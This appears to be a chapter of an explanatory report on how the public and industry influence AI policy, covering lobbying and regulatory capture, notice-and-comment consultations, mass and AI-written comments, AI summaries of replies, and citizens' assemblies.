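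Tanglis and O'Grady also report that 82% of the lobbying was for corporations and their trade groups, and the rest was for unions, universities, advocacy groups and others. These are shares of 6,110 pairings between a lobbyist and a client, not shares of organisations, so Microsoft counts 63 times and a charity with one lobbyist counts once. The figures also include anyone who mentioned AI even once during the year. Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association are among the 30 largest clients, and they may care more about copyright or medical software than about frontier models.

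None of these numbers measures influence. Anthropic spent $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026), and spent even more in the second. It still faced the Commerce Department's restriction in June. Lobbying may have helped end the restriction, but companies also spend more when they are in trouble. Despite the industry's lobbying, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

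The filings don't show what a company asked for, either. Anthropic's listed subjects included export controls and a bill on who should pay for data centres' electricity. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that listing a subject doesn't show whether a company supports or opposes each part of a bill.

### What would count as capture

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from the industry's influence on policymakers. This definition excludes bad laws that the industry had no part in and good laws that it wanted.

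Researchers interviewed experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Regulatory capture could make a law too weak or cause it to shut out new competitors. It could also lead officials to enforce a good law unevenly, or leave an agency without the money to enforce it at all. Most of the experts worried about weak rules or none. The older fear that large companies would use strict rules to keep out competitors came up in only three interviews, although it is common in public debate about AI.

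Wei and colleagues identified 15 channels of influence and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy. The table shows some of the answers.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding laboratories that need the companies' computing power |
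| Information management | 9 | Publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Officials wanting to be close to a famous chief executive |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Contributions to campaigns |
| Private threats | 0 | Threatening a regulator with bad publicity |

The counts show how many experts considered a channel important, which may differ from how well it works. Experts can easily see advocacy, for example, but might never hear about a private threat. The interviews took place before the AI super PACs existed, so donations would probably rank higher today. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was captured at the time, though many were concerned about the industry's influence.

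Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a higher standard of proof. They complain that scholars and journalists too often infer capture from the fact that a rule suits an industry. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the federal railway commission, because it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only what a lawyer with a stake in the matter expected.

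In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), a chapter of the same book, Carpenter lists innocent reasons why a rule might match an industry's wishes. The regulator may be representing people who want the same thing, or the public's interest and the industry's may happen to coincide. If Congress required outside tests under a single national standard, Ruth and a large AI company might both be pleased. To claim capture, Carpenter and Moss argue, a researcher should provide

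1. an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
3. deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

The first requirement is the hardest to meet. Coglianese observes in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that people tend to see capture wherever they disagree with a policy. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off scrapping or completely replacing the regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does some good but less than it could. Weak capture is a reason to repair the regulation rather than abolish it.

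### Europe's code for general-purpose AI

The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is documented well enough to try this test. The AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and the Code, which companies can choose to sign, sets out how to meet them. In September 2024, the European Commission appointed thirteen experts to write the Code, with feedback from about a thousand participants.

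*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group, draws on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers. It reports that the companies that provide models attended special workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, while other participants, including human rights groups and writers, joined crowded online meetings where they could not unmute themselves or post comments. These participants submitted questions in advance and voted on which ones officials should answer. They got a workshop of their own only after the third draft, when officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

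Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers. The AI Act partly supports this complaint because, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, it gives providers the leading role in drafting the Code and others a supporting role.

The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that companies must assess and reduce. Google and Microsoft each asked, in identical words, for discrimination to become an optional risk. The third draft made it optional, so companies would have to consider it only if they could reasonably foresee the risk and if it was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. The third draft also replaced a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright with a promise of "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output.

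Several of Wei and colleagues' channels appear here. The companies used private meetings and lobbying papers, and they argued that strict requirements would stifle innovation, which suited a Commission that had already decided to cut regulation. The consultants who helped the Commission run the process also had business ties to companies such as Microsoft. Euronews (2025) reports that the campaign groups were taking a complaint about the consultants to the European Ombudsman. A professor of public management told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

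The result is less certain under Carpenter and Moss's test. The public interest can be defined by what the legislature intended, and under the AI Act foreseeable harm to fundamental rights can be a systemic risk. Moving discrimination to the optional list therefore looks like a shift away from the public interest. But the Act also requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the companies could reply that biased software existed long before those models did. The test's other requirement, a shift towards the industry's interest, is easier to satisfy because the text moved towards what Google and Microsoft had requested.

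The identical wording is good evidence that the companies acted deliberately, since two competitors are very unlikely to have chosen it by accident. It is harder to tell whether they caused the change, because the US government was also pressing the Commission, and the Commission had promised that the Code would add no "extra burden". The drafters also needed signatures, because a voluntary code that no large company signs achieves little. A better test would list every change that each side requested and count how many it got, whereas Corporate Europe Observatory concentrates on requests that the companies won.

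The discrimination clause is therefore a plausible but unproven case of weak capture. The investigation appeared in April 2025, three months before the final Code, so it can't show which changes lasted. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) argues that the Code could still be valuable for governing AI worldwide, which would rule out strong capture. By March 2026, 24 providers had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta had refused, so the companies had not simply written a code they all liked.

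### Who else speaks, and for whom

Organised groups other than companies also try to influence AI policy. They differ in whom they can claim to represent and in what happens if they represent those people badly.

| Voice | Speaks for | Basis of its authority | Who can hold it to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unions | Their members | Members elect the leaders | Members |
| Artists' organisations | Member artists, associations or companies | Membership | Members |
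| Religious bodies | Their believers, or a moral tradition | Religious office and teaching | Varies; believers can leave |
| AI safety groups | A cause | Expertise and argument | Boards and donors |
| Scientists who sign open letters | Themselves | Knowledge of the subject | Other scientists, informally |
| Company staff who speak out | Themselves | Inside knowledge | Employers and courts |

Unions have the clearest authority, though only about one in ten American workers belongs to one. In Colorado, labour had seats in the governor's working group. The weaker law that resulted still requires companies to tell people when AI helps make an important decision about them, such as whether to hire them, and to let them appeal. Kjersten Forseth of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, called it "a good first step", according to The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over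 AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, was less satisfied and blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent. The unions' support shows that workers' representatives preferred this law to the alternatives they thought they could get, which may have included no law.

Groups that lobby on AI and creative work do not always speak for artists. The Recording Industry Association of America represents record companies, whose interests can differ from those of musicians. The European Writers' Council represents writers' associations. Its secretary general, Nicole Pfister Fetz, took part in drafting the EU Code but could not get a full list of the other participants. To find allies, she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards, work that a large company could have given to an assistant.

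Religious bodies can reach people who don't follow debates about AI policy. In January 2025, the Vatican published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long document on AI that discusses work, war and human dignity. Catholics do not elect the pope, and many disagree with the Church on other subjects, so the Church's position on AI is weak evidence of what Catholics want.

AI safety groups often ask for rules that most people want. In those cases the groups represent the public substantively, although the public did not choose and cannot dismiss them. Their priorities may still differ from the public's. A group that worries mainly about human extinction could give up protections for workers in exchange for a law on frontier models. The Pragmatic Skeptics in California, who worry most about jobs and prices, would have reason to object.

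Open letters by scientists draw on expertise. In 2023, many leading researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement named no policy, so a signatory could support almost any law or none. Tanglis and O'Grady note that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed it. Scientists may also have ties to the industry. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises a paper that called for more evidence before governments commit to strict regulation, because some of that paper's contributors had industry ties that readers could not easily see.

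Staff who resign or speak out can tell officials things their company would rather withhold. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about AI's dangers. Employees can also press a company from inside, as OpenAI's did when they objected to Greg Brockman's second donation to Leading the Future. But they risk their careers, and many own shares that would lose value if their warnings led to strict rules. The law may not protect them. California's SB 53 was promoted as protecting whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

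### The case for lobbying

The best defence of lobbying is that officials need the industry's knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says that the US federal government has a severe shortage of staff with AI expertise, partly because it can't match the industry's pay. The more detailed a rule is, the more the people writing it need to know about the systems it covers, and the companies have most of that knowledge. If Congress required outside tests without consulting any developer, it might choose tests that don't work. Wei and colleagues accept this and call some industry participation inevitable and desirable.

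This is a good reason to consult companies, but it doesn't justify consulting them in private or before anyone else. The chairs of the EU Code could have received the same technical advice in workshops that writers and human rights groups could watch, with some sessions closed to protect trade secrets.

Another defence is that companies disagree, so officials hear more than one side. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told reporters that all the money is on the side of no regulation, since Anthropic's chief executive helps to fund Public First. Companies that publish their models and companies that keep them secret have good reason to expose each other's weak arguments. But these disputes help the public only on questions that divide the industry. Companies that disagree about open models may all want quicker permits for data centres,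 and officials would then have to hear the objections from someone else.

Wei and colleagues suggest building technical expertise inside government and involving outsiders before officials draft a proposal. One of their interviewees thought that making officials disclose their meetings with lobbyists would help only slightly. Disclosure would tell voters that a senator had met company lobbyists, but the senator would still need staff who could judge whether the lobbyists' claims were right.

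## Public consultations: who answers and what is used

Members of the public can take part in a consultation without a lobbyist. When a US agency asks for comments on AI, it puts an individual's letter in the same public file as Google's, and for some decisions it must legally consider both. Whether a letter is likely to influence the result depends on the kind of consultation and on how officials, and increasingly software, sort the replies.

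### How notice and comment works

American agencies generally make binding rules through notice and comment, a procedure that Congress created in 1946. Suppose Congress gave an agency power over chatbots, and the agency wanted outsiders to test any chatbot that children use. It would normally have to

1. publish the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal
2. invite written comments from anyone until a deadline
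3. consider the relevant points and decide whether to keep, change or drop each part of the proposal
4. publish the final rule and explain its basis and purpose

The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives) entitles people to submit "data, views, or arguments", so they may send an opinion without any evidence. The Act exempts general statements of policy from this comment procedure, and an agency can also skip it for good cause.

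Courts give agencies a reason to take comments seriously. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, explains that judges can set aside a rule as arbitrary and often check its reasoning closely for errors. They also expect agencies to answer significant comments. If an agency required chatbot tests without answering a developer's warning that they would expose children's private messages, a judge might strike the rule down.

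*How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that the law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive during notice and comment. An agency can lawfully adopt a rule that 90% of commenters oppose if it addresses their arguments.

Comments sometimes change rules. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments to 44 agencies from 2016 to 2026 and used language models to match them to the text of rules. Agencies took wording directly from about 11% of the matched comments on provisions they modified and 26% of those on provisions they added. These figures leave out provisions that agencies didn't change, so the average comment has less effect. An agency may also acknowledge a comment without acting on it. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) cites research on 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies'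 references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

Fan and Yao examined 36 sets of rules from the Environmental Protection Agency, splitting each into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a pollution limit. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters addressed and 51.5% of the rest. But when they compared obligations within the same set of rules, the difference could have been due to chance, and most revisions were to obligations that no commenter mentioned. The agency was about as likely to revise an obligation that someone supported (68%) as one that someone opposed (62%), which suggests that it wasn't deciding by the number of comments on each side.

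Fan and Yao conclude that the inequality begins before the agency reads anything. To influence the chatbot rule, Ruth would have to learn that it existed, find the clause on testing in a document that might be 200 pages long, and understand what it required, whereas a company can pay a lawyer to do this.

### The Action Plan and its 10,068 replies

In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. From 6 February to 15 March, the White House's science office asked the public what should go in it. This was a request for information, which does not propose a rule, so the 1946 law did not require the office to consider the replies or answer them.

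NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* contains 10,068 replies to the government's request for comments on its AI Action Plan, about one for every 26,000 American adults. NITRD, the government office that coordinates computing research, published them after officials removed duplicates and irrelevant submissions. The plan's stated purpose was to enhance America's "AI dominance" and keep unnecessarily burdensome requirements from hampering private companies, so the president had chosen the direction before anybody replied. A respondent could ask for mandatory outside testing, but would first have to persuade officials that it was not the kind of burden they had set out to prevent.

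In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) compared the replies with the finished plan using topic modelling, which finds subjects that recur across a large set of texts. Individuals wrote mostly about AI's effects on life, while other groups were more concerned with its development. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and represented individuals' concerns less.

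Low topic overlap is better evidence of neglect than high overlap is of agreement. A plan that hardly mentions something that worries thousands of people can't do much about it. But a plan can discuss a subject at length and propose the opposite of what the people who raised it wanted. For example, an illustrator who wants to be paid for the use of her drawings and a company that wants to use them for free are both writing about copyright.

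The overlap also does not show that companies influenced the plan. Officials who had already decided to pursue AI dominance would probably have written about security and development even if no company had replied. A researcher can compare the text of a proposed rule before and after comments, but the White House asked for ideas before it had published any text of the plan.

Companies also disagreed with one another. Shortly before the plan appeared, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) closely read 45 organisations' submissions for *The People Have Spoken*. OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted federal law to override state AI laws. IBM preferred voluntary assessments of high-risk systems, while Anthropic wanted the government to require tests if there was evidence of critical national security risks. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, asked for legally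 enforceable audits for bias. A plan could therefore share most of its topics with the private sector's submissions and still reject Anthropic's position on testing.

Carvão and colleagues also had a language model sort all 10,068 replies. Only 265 came from technology companies and venture capital firms. The model put 9,318 under "civil society", but this category included trade associations and the bank JPMorgan Chase as well as individuals, so the category's replies do not measure what the public wants.

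The model discarded the other 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. One of them said that AI "has no place in the future of America", which is a clear opinion, though it gives officials little to work with. The model assigned the remaining replies to six worldviews, which ranged from "accelerationist" to "safety advocate" and didn't include opposition to AI. It could not find a valid second label for 463 civil society replies, many of which called for strict regulation or even a halt to development.

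People chose for themselves whether to write, so the replies can't be the representative snapshot of American opinion that Carvão and colleagues call them. Someone who believed that AI companies had stolen her work had far more reason to reply than someone who was mildly uneasy about chatbots.

### Which comments count as substantive

One worry about consultations is that companies could use them to capture regulators. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has described how well-resourced groups can gain an advantage by submitting more technical information than anyone else can. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 40 federal consultations related to AI, which drew 13,698 comments. The study analysed 2,664 of these and counted the sources each one cited.

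In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of capture.

Their result is evidence against one form of regulatory capture but not others. A well-known company may not need to cite sources to get an official's attention, and it can make its case in private meetings. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate, so companies may leave the formal arguments to them. Tran and colleagues also didn't measure whether any of the evidence affected a decision, partly because many of the consultations haven't led to regulation.

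The choice of comments also matters. Tran and colleagues removed attachments shorter than two pages because earlier research had found them unlikely to be substantive. This excluded 10,452 comments, about three-quarters of the total. Of these, 8,327 (80%) came from individuals, and most of the rest were form letters.

The filter is reasonable for a study of citations, since a one-page letter rarely has any. But it means that the results describe people and organisations who write at length. It also counts comments as substantive if they are long enough to contain evidence, and length is a poor test of whether a comment contains a preference. Ruth could write half a page describing her daughter's use of a chatbot and asking for outside testing before release. The filter would remove her letter, even though it would state a policy preference more clearly than many of the polls do.

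Officials designing a test can learn more from a long technical submission than from Ruth, but those deciding whether to require tests at all have good reason to read her letter, because that decision depends partly on which risks people are willing to accept. The Action Plan consultation asked about priorities, so a short answer could be relevant. Individuals can also give technical answers. Spangher and colleagues classed nearly one in ten of individuals' comments, across all subjects, as the work of a specialist.

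### Australia, Colombia and the United States

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three governments' consultations on AI. The US consultation was a 2024 request for information about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | 1 June–4 August 2023 | 29 January–6 February 2024 | 20 February–27 March 2024 |
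| Submissions | 510 (447 published) | 73 | 326 |
| From individuals | 36% | 1% | 74% |
| From firms or the private sector | 24% | 25% | 9% |
| From universities and researchers | 15% | 58% | 8% |
| What the government said afterwards | Linked some comments to specific actions | Said comments had improved its plan | Said it had sought comments |

The Australian percentages cover only published submissions. Colombia's form asked people which sector they worked in, so a professor writing on her own behalf would probably count as academia. The gap between 1% and 74% is therefore partly due to differences in record-keeping.

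Aaronson and Moreno stress that less than 1% of each population took part. A good poll of 1,000 people can represent a large country, so the small share alone is not a serious problem. But people who reply to a consultation differ from those who don't, and the governments did little to reach the people who don't reply. The American request had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions. Colombia released its draft two days before a consultation that lasted just over a week, and one respondent complained that the document was hard to find. Australia did better, with a virtual town hall for 345 people and several smaller meetings.

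According to Aaronson and Moreno, all three governments acknowledged the comments but none was responsive to them. The evidence is strongest for Colombia, which published its final plan six days after the consultation closed and kept the draft's structure and content. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analysed the comments and incorporated relevant contributions, but the plan did not identify any changes.

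Their verdict seems too harsh on Australia. Its interim report answered particular submissions and announced a temporary expert group on AI safeguards, after people had asked for specialised oversight. The government might have created the group anyway, but it did more than acknowledge the submissions. In the American case, outsiders cannot tell whether officials ignored the comments or used them without saying so, so commenters could not find out whether writing had been worthwhile. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD survey in which only 32% of people thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

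### Mass campaigns and AI-written comments

Many comments come from mass campaigns, in which an organisation writes a letter and thousands of people send it. Marcum and Paine found that the main federal website published an average of about 279,000 comments a year on proposed rules from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. A few controversial proposals attracted much of the total.

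Officials can learn something from a letter campaign about how much people care, since each real sender cared enough to act. But agencies look for new arguments, and a thousand copies of a letter contain only one set of them. Researchers also group or discard copies. Tran and colleagues show two nearly identical letters against letting AI companies train on creative work without permission, one from an artist in animation and the other from a small-business owner. Their study excluded such letters, though both writers may have been sincere.

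The number of comments still matters to journalists and politicians, so campaigners have a reason to inflate it. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on the federal website could claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on one proposal, and the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grants when the true figure was about 164,000.

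Some campaigns also invent the senders. Fortune (2021) reports that a broadband industry group spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million fake comments to the Federal Communications Commission when it was considering repealing its net neutrality rules. According to the group's internal documents, the aim was to give the commission's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

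AI makes mass comment campaigns cheaper to run and harder to detect. Software can easily find 20,000 copies of one letter, but a language model can write 20,000 letters that make the same argument in different words. In June 2025, a Californian air quality agency received more than 20,000 comments against two proposed rules on gas appliances. Government Technology reports that they came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. The agency's board then rejected the rules.

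The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) says that most of the people who answered the agency's enquiries denied having sent the comments. Planning Magazine reports that the agency contacted about 175 senders, and that three of the five who replied said they had not written. The agency did not establish that AI had written the comments. Three denials are enough to justify an investigation, but they can't show how many of the 20,000 comments were fake or whether the comments changed the board's decision.

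Even honest use of AI could overwhelm officials. In FedScoop's *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*, an adviser at the Department of Transportation says requests that used to get about 10 replies now get 500 because people use chatbots to write their replies. He was talking about government purchasing, but policy consultations are just as easy to answer with a chatbot. A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give each agency a year to adopt a policy on posting and considering computer-generated and mass comments.

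A ban on AI-written comments would hurt people like Ruth, who could use a chatbot to find the relevant clause and explain how it would affect her daughter. But the chatbot may change what she wanted to say. Spangher and colleagues tested this in part by asking AI models how they would change 558 sets of proposed rules, then comparing the answers with real comments. The table shows the share of points with each feature. Most of the AI figures are for GPT-5-mini.

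| | Human comments | AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends modifying the proposal | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| Opposes the proposal outright | 30.4% | 5.1% |
| Argues about procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Argues from values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Argues from experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Spangher and colleagues also found that, when AI and human comments addressed the same point, the AI comments tended to agree with some groups more often than others. GPT-4o-mini's comments agreed with government commenters 68% of the time and with labour unions 38% of the time. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5, whose comments agreed with industry 68% of the time and with unions 61%. Newer models may be more balanced still. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of commenter, such as a union, did not reliably remove the skew.

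The models in this test wrote without being told a user's opinion. If Ruth instructs a chatbot to oppose a rule because of what happened to her daughter, it will probably do so. The results are more worrying for people who ask only for a comment on the rule and send whatever comes back. If many people did that, officials would receive thousands of moderate, procedural suggestions and might wrongly conclude that few people objected to the rule.

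### When AI summarises the replies

Governments also use AI to help analyse public comments. At least seven US federal agencies report doing this, according to Spangher and colleagues. For a consultation on its national AI strategy, Canada used several language models, with human review, to process more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people.

Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, checked two of the official summaries against the original replies. One covered education and skills (2,496 replies) and the other safe AI and public trust (2,757 replies), and each was six sentences long. Mahajan used software to turn every reply and every summary sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If *eᵢ* is the list for person *i*'s reply and *s₁* to *s₆* are the lists for the summary's sentences, then

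*coverageᵢ = the largest of cos(eᵢ, s₁), …, cos(eᵢ, s₆)*

The cosine is close to 1 when two texts have very similar meanings and near 0 when they are unrelated. A person's coverage is therefore high if at least one sentence of the summary is similar in meaning to what she wrote.

For comparison, Mahajan repeatedly drew six replies at random and treated them as the summary. On education, average coverage was 0.514 for the official summary and 0.565 for the random replies. On trust, it was 0.533 and 0.579. The official summaries scored 9% and 8% lower than the random replies. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the officials, because replies from the public may resemble each other in style, while an official summary uses policy language.

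Mahajan counts people as excluded if their coverage is more than one standard deviation below the average. By this measure, 16.9% were excluded on education and 15.3% on trust. These totals mean little by themselves, since about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution lies that far below its average. The makeup of the excluded group is more informative. The table shows some of the groups that Mahajan's software sorted the replies into.

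| Topic | Group | People | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
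| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | Workforce skills | 335 | 0.0% |

Mahajan concludes that the summaries mostly lost dissent and criticism. The groups with the highest exclusion rates fit this well, but there are exceptions. Half of those who wanted transparency and regulation were excluded, although many politicians would consider their view mainstream. Hardly any sceptics of AI in education were excluded, perhaps because the measure has the same weakness as topic overlap. A sentence in favour of AI in schools may closely resemble a reply against it, so a summary that contradicts a sceptic can still count as covering her.

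Short or unusual replies were also more likely to be left out. A brief, angry letter from someone who distrusts the process is therefore at a disadvantage for several reasons.

The study doesn't show that AI caused the losses, because people reviewed the results at several stages and the study had no summary written entirely by humans for comparison. Officials reading all 2,757 replies themselves might have left out the same groups. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* reports that a government spokesperson did not comment on how officials had weighted the responses.

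Before publishing a summary, officials could run Mahajan's check with the free tool that accompanies the study and add a sentence for any large group the draft missed. In Canada, one sentence about distrust of technology companies and those who oversee them might have covered most of the 193 people in the group with the highest exclusion rate.

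## Citizens' assemblies, company consultations and AI stand-ins

A mini-public is a small group, usually drawn by lot to resemble the population, that studies an issue, discusses it and gives a judgement. In a consultation, by contrast, people choose whether to respond, and most never do. A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets for several days and writes recommendations. A deliberative poll asks a sample the same questions before and after discussion to see which opinions change. AI companies have also consulted the public, and researchers are testing AI agents that argue on a person's behalf. Any of these can produce a more considered opinion than an ordinary poll, but they give the public power only if somebody has to act on the result.

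### How a mini-public works

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in the canton of Vaud. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), to choose the participants, the organisers sent a questionnaire about AI to 7,000 randomly selected addresses supplied by the Federal Statistical Office. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing and available to attend all four days.

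Those 177 already differed from the people who had only filled in the questionnaire, as the table shows.

| | Replied (734) | Willing to attend (177) | Attended (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a university-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Placed themselves on the right (8–10 on a 0–10 scale) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Lived in Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The organisers corrected for this with a weighted lottery. For a single trait, a volunteer's weight would be

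*weight = target share ÷ share among volunteers*

If the target for graduates were 37.5%, each graduate would have a weight of 0.76 and each non-graduate a weight of 1.23, so a non-graduate would be about 1.6 times as likely to get a place. The organisers weighted for age, sex, education and political position at the same time.

Weights can't correct for a trait the organisers leave out. The 40 members voted in Swiss referendums unusually often, and the organisers suspect the technical subject put off people who felt they knew little about AI.

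| Stage | Bias it reduces | Bias it can bring in |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery with quotas | Organised groups fill the room | People willing to give up four days differ from those who aren't |
| Briefing | Members judge without knowing the basics | Organisers choose the speakers |
| Small-group discussion | Members consider only their own situation | Confident members talk more, and others may go along with them |
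| Vote | A few loud members decide what the group thinks | Vague proposals win more easily than specific ones |

The briefing deserves the most suspicion. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, which organised the assembly, gave the main introduction to AI. Members also heard from one national politician each from the Centre party and the Greens, but none from the Swiss People's Party, the largest in parliament. The assembly then proposed lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. Members might have supported this anyway, since universities were the most trusted institutions in the questionnaire. They also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people new to a subject can't easily tell what a speaker has left out. Frazier and Reddie (2026) warn in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* that on highly specialised questions,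 a lay panel will follow the most persuasive expert framing.

### What assemblies have asked for

The Swiss members agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit ethical practice. None of the proposals was for testing frontier models before release, although 63% of people who answered the questionnaire were very worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable.

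By the end, members viewed AI more favourably on average, a statistically significant change. Learning about AI may have reassured them, or four days with enthusiastic researchers may have influenced them, but there was no comparison group to show which. They still asked for a new regulator, a new tax and audits, so fear of AI can't be the only reason people want rules for it.

Nobody had to act on the proposals. The organisers run a research centre, which has no power to create a federal office or a tax, and they say the results are meant to "inform" academic, institutional and political thinking.

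The European Commission has far more power, since it proposes EU laws. About 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states gave it 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, after three sessions that covered many subjects, including AI. According to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, the Commission said the recommendations would inform its work, which does not commit it to adopting any of them.

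The United States has had local versions, including an assembly in Snohomish, Washington, and panels in Utah. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, writes that organisations treated many early exercises on AI as "nice to have" and kept them separate from real decisions. Rose argues that governments would gain trust by taking public input seriously, and cites Taiwan, where trust in government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 as officials adopted new digital tools for consulting citizens. The rise is weak evidence for this argument, because Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and handled the first year of the Covid pandemic well.

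The most ambitious proposal is the global assembly on the pace of AI development suggested by Landemore and her co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. They compare the race between AI companies to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each company, racing is worth 4 whatever the others do, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If *q* is the chance that the others will slow down, a company should slow down when

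*10q > 4*

or when it thinks the chance is above 40%. Companies in this position don't need a world government to force them to slow down, but they do need a reason to trust each other. Landemore and Tang think this requires inspections and a witness whom every side finds credible. Evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds, can't reassure a rival government.

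An assembly independent of companies and governments might be more credible, but neither the US nor the Chinese government would have to accept its judgement. The argument also depends on the payoffs, because a government that valued winning the race at 12 would keep racing even if it were certain everybody else would slow down.

### Companies that consult the public

AI companies write documents that set out how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, let members of the public help write one. *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) explains that the two organizations asked about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The sample was roughly representative by age, gender, income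 and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how the researchers combined the results into a constitution and trained a language model to follow it. Public preferences therefore changed a model, which is more than the Swiss assembly achieved. But the exercise was a pilot, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, and gave the public no lasting right to amend Claude's rules.

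In a similar exercise in 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people largely agreed with the document and that the company adopted changes where they didn't. OpenAI decided which changes to make. Meta's deliberations with Stanford University have grown into a joint effort by several companies, according to Rose, who used to work at Meta. The companies ask people around the world how to design AI.

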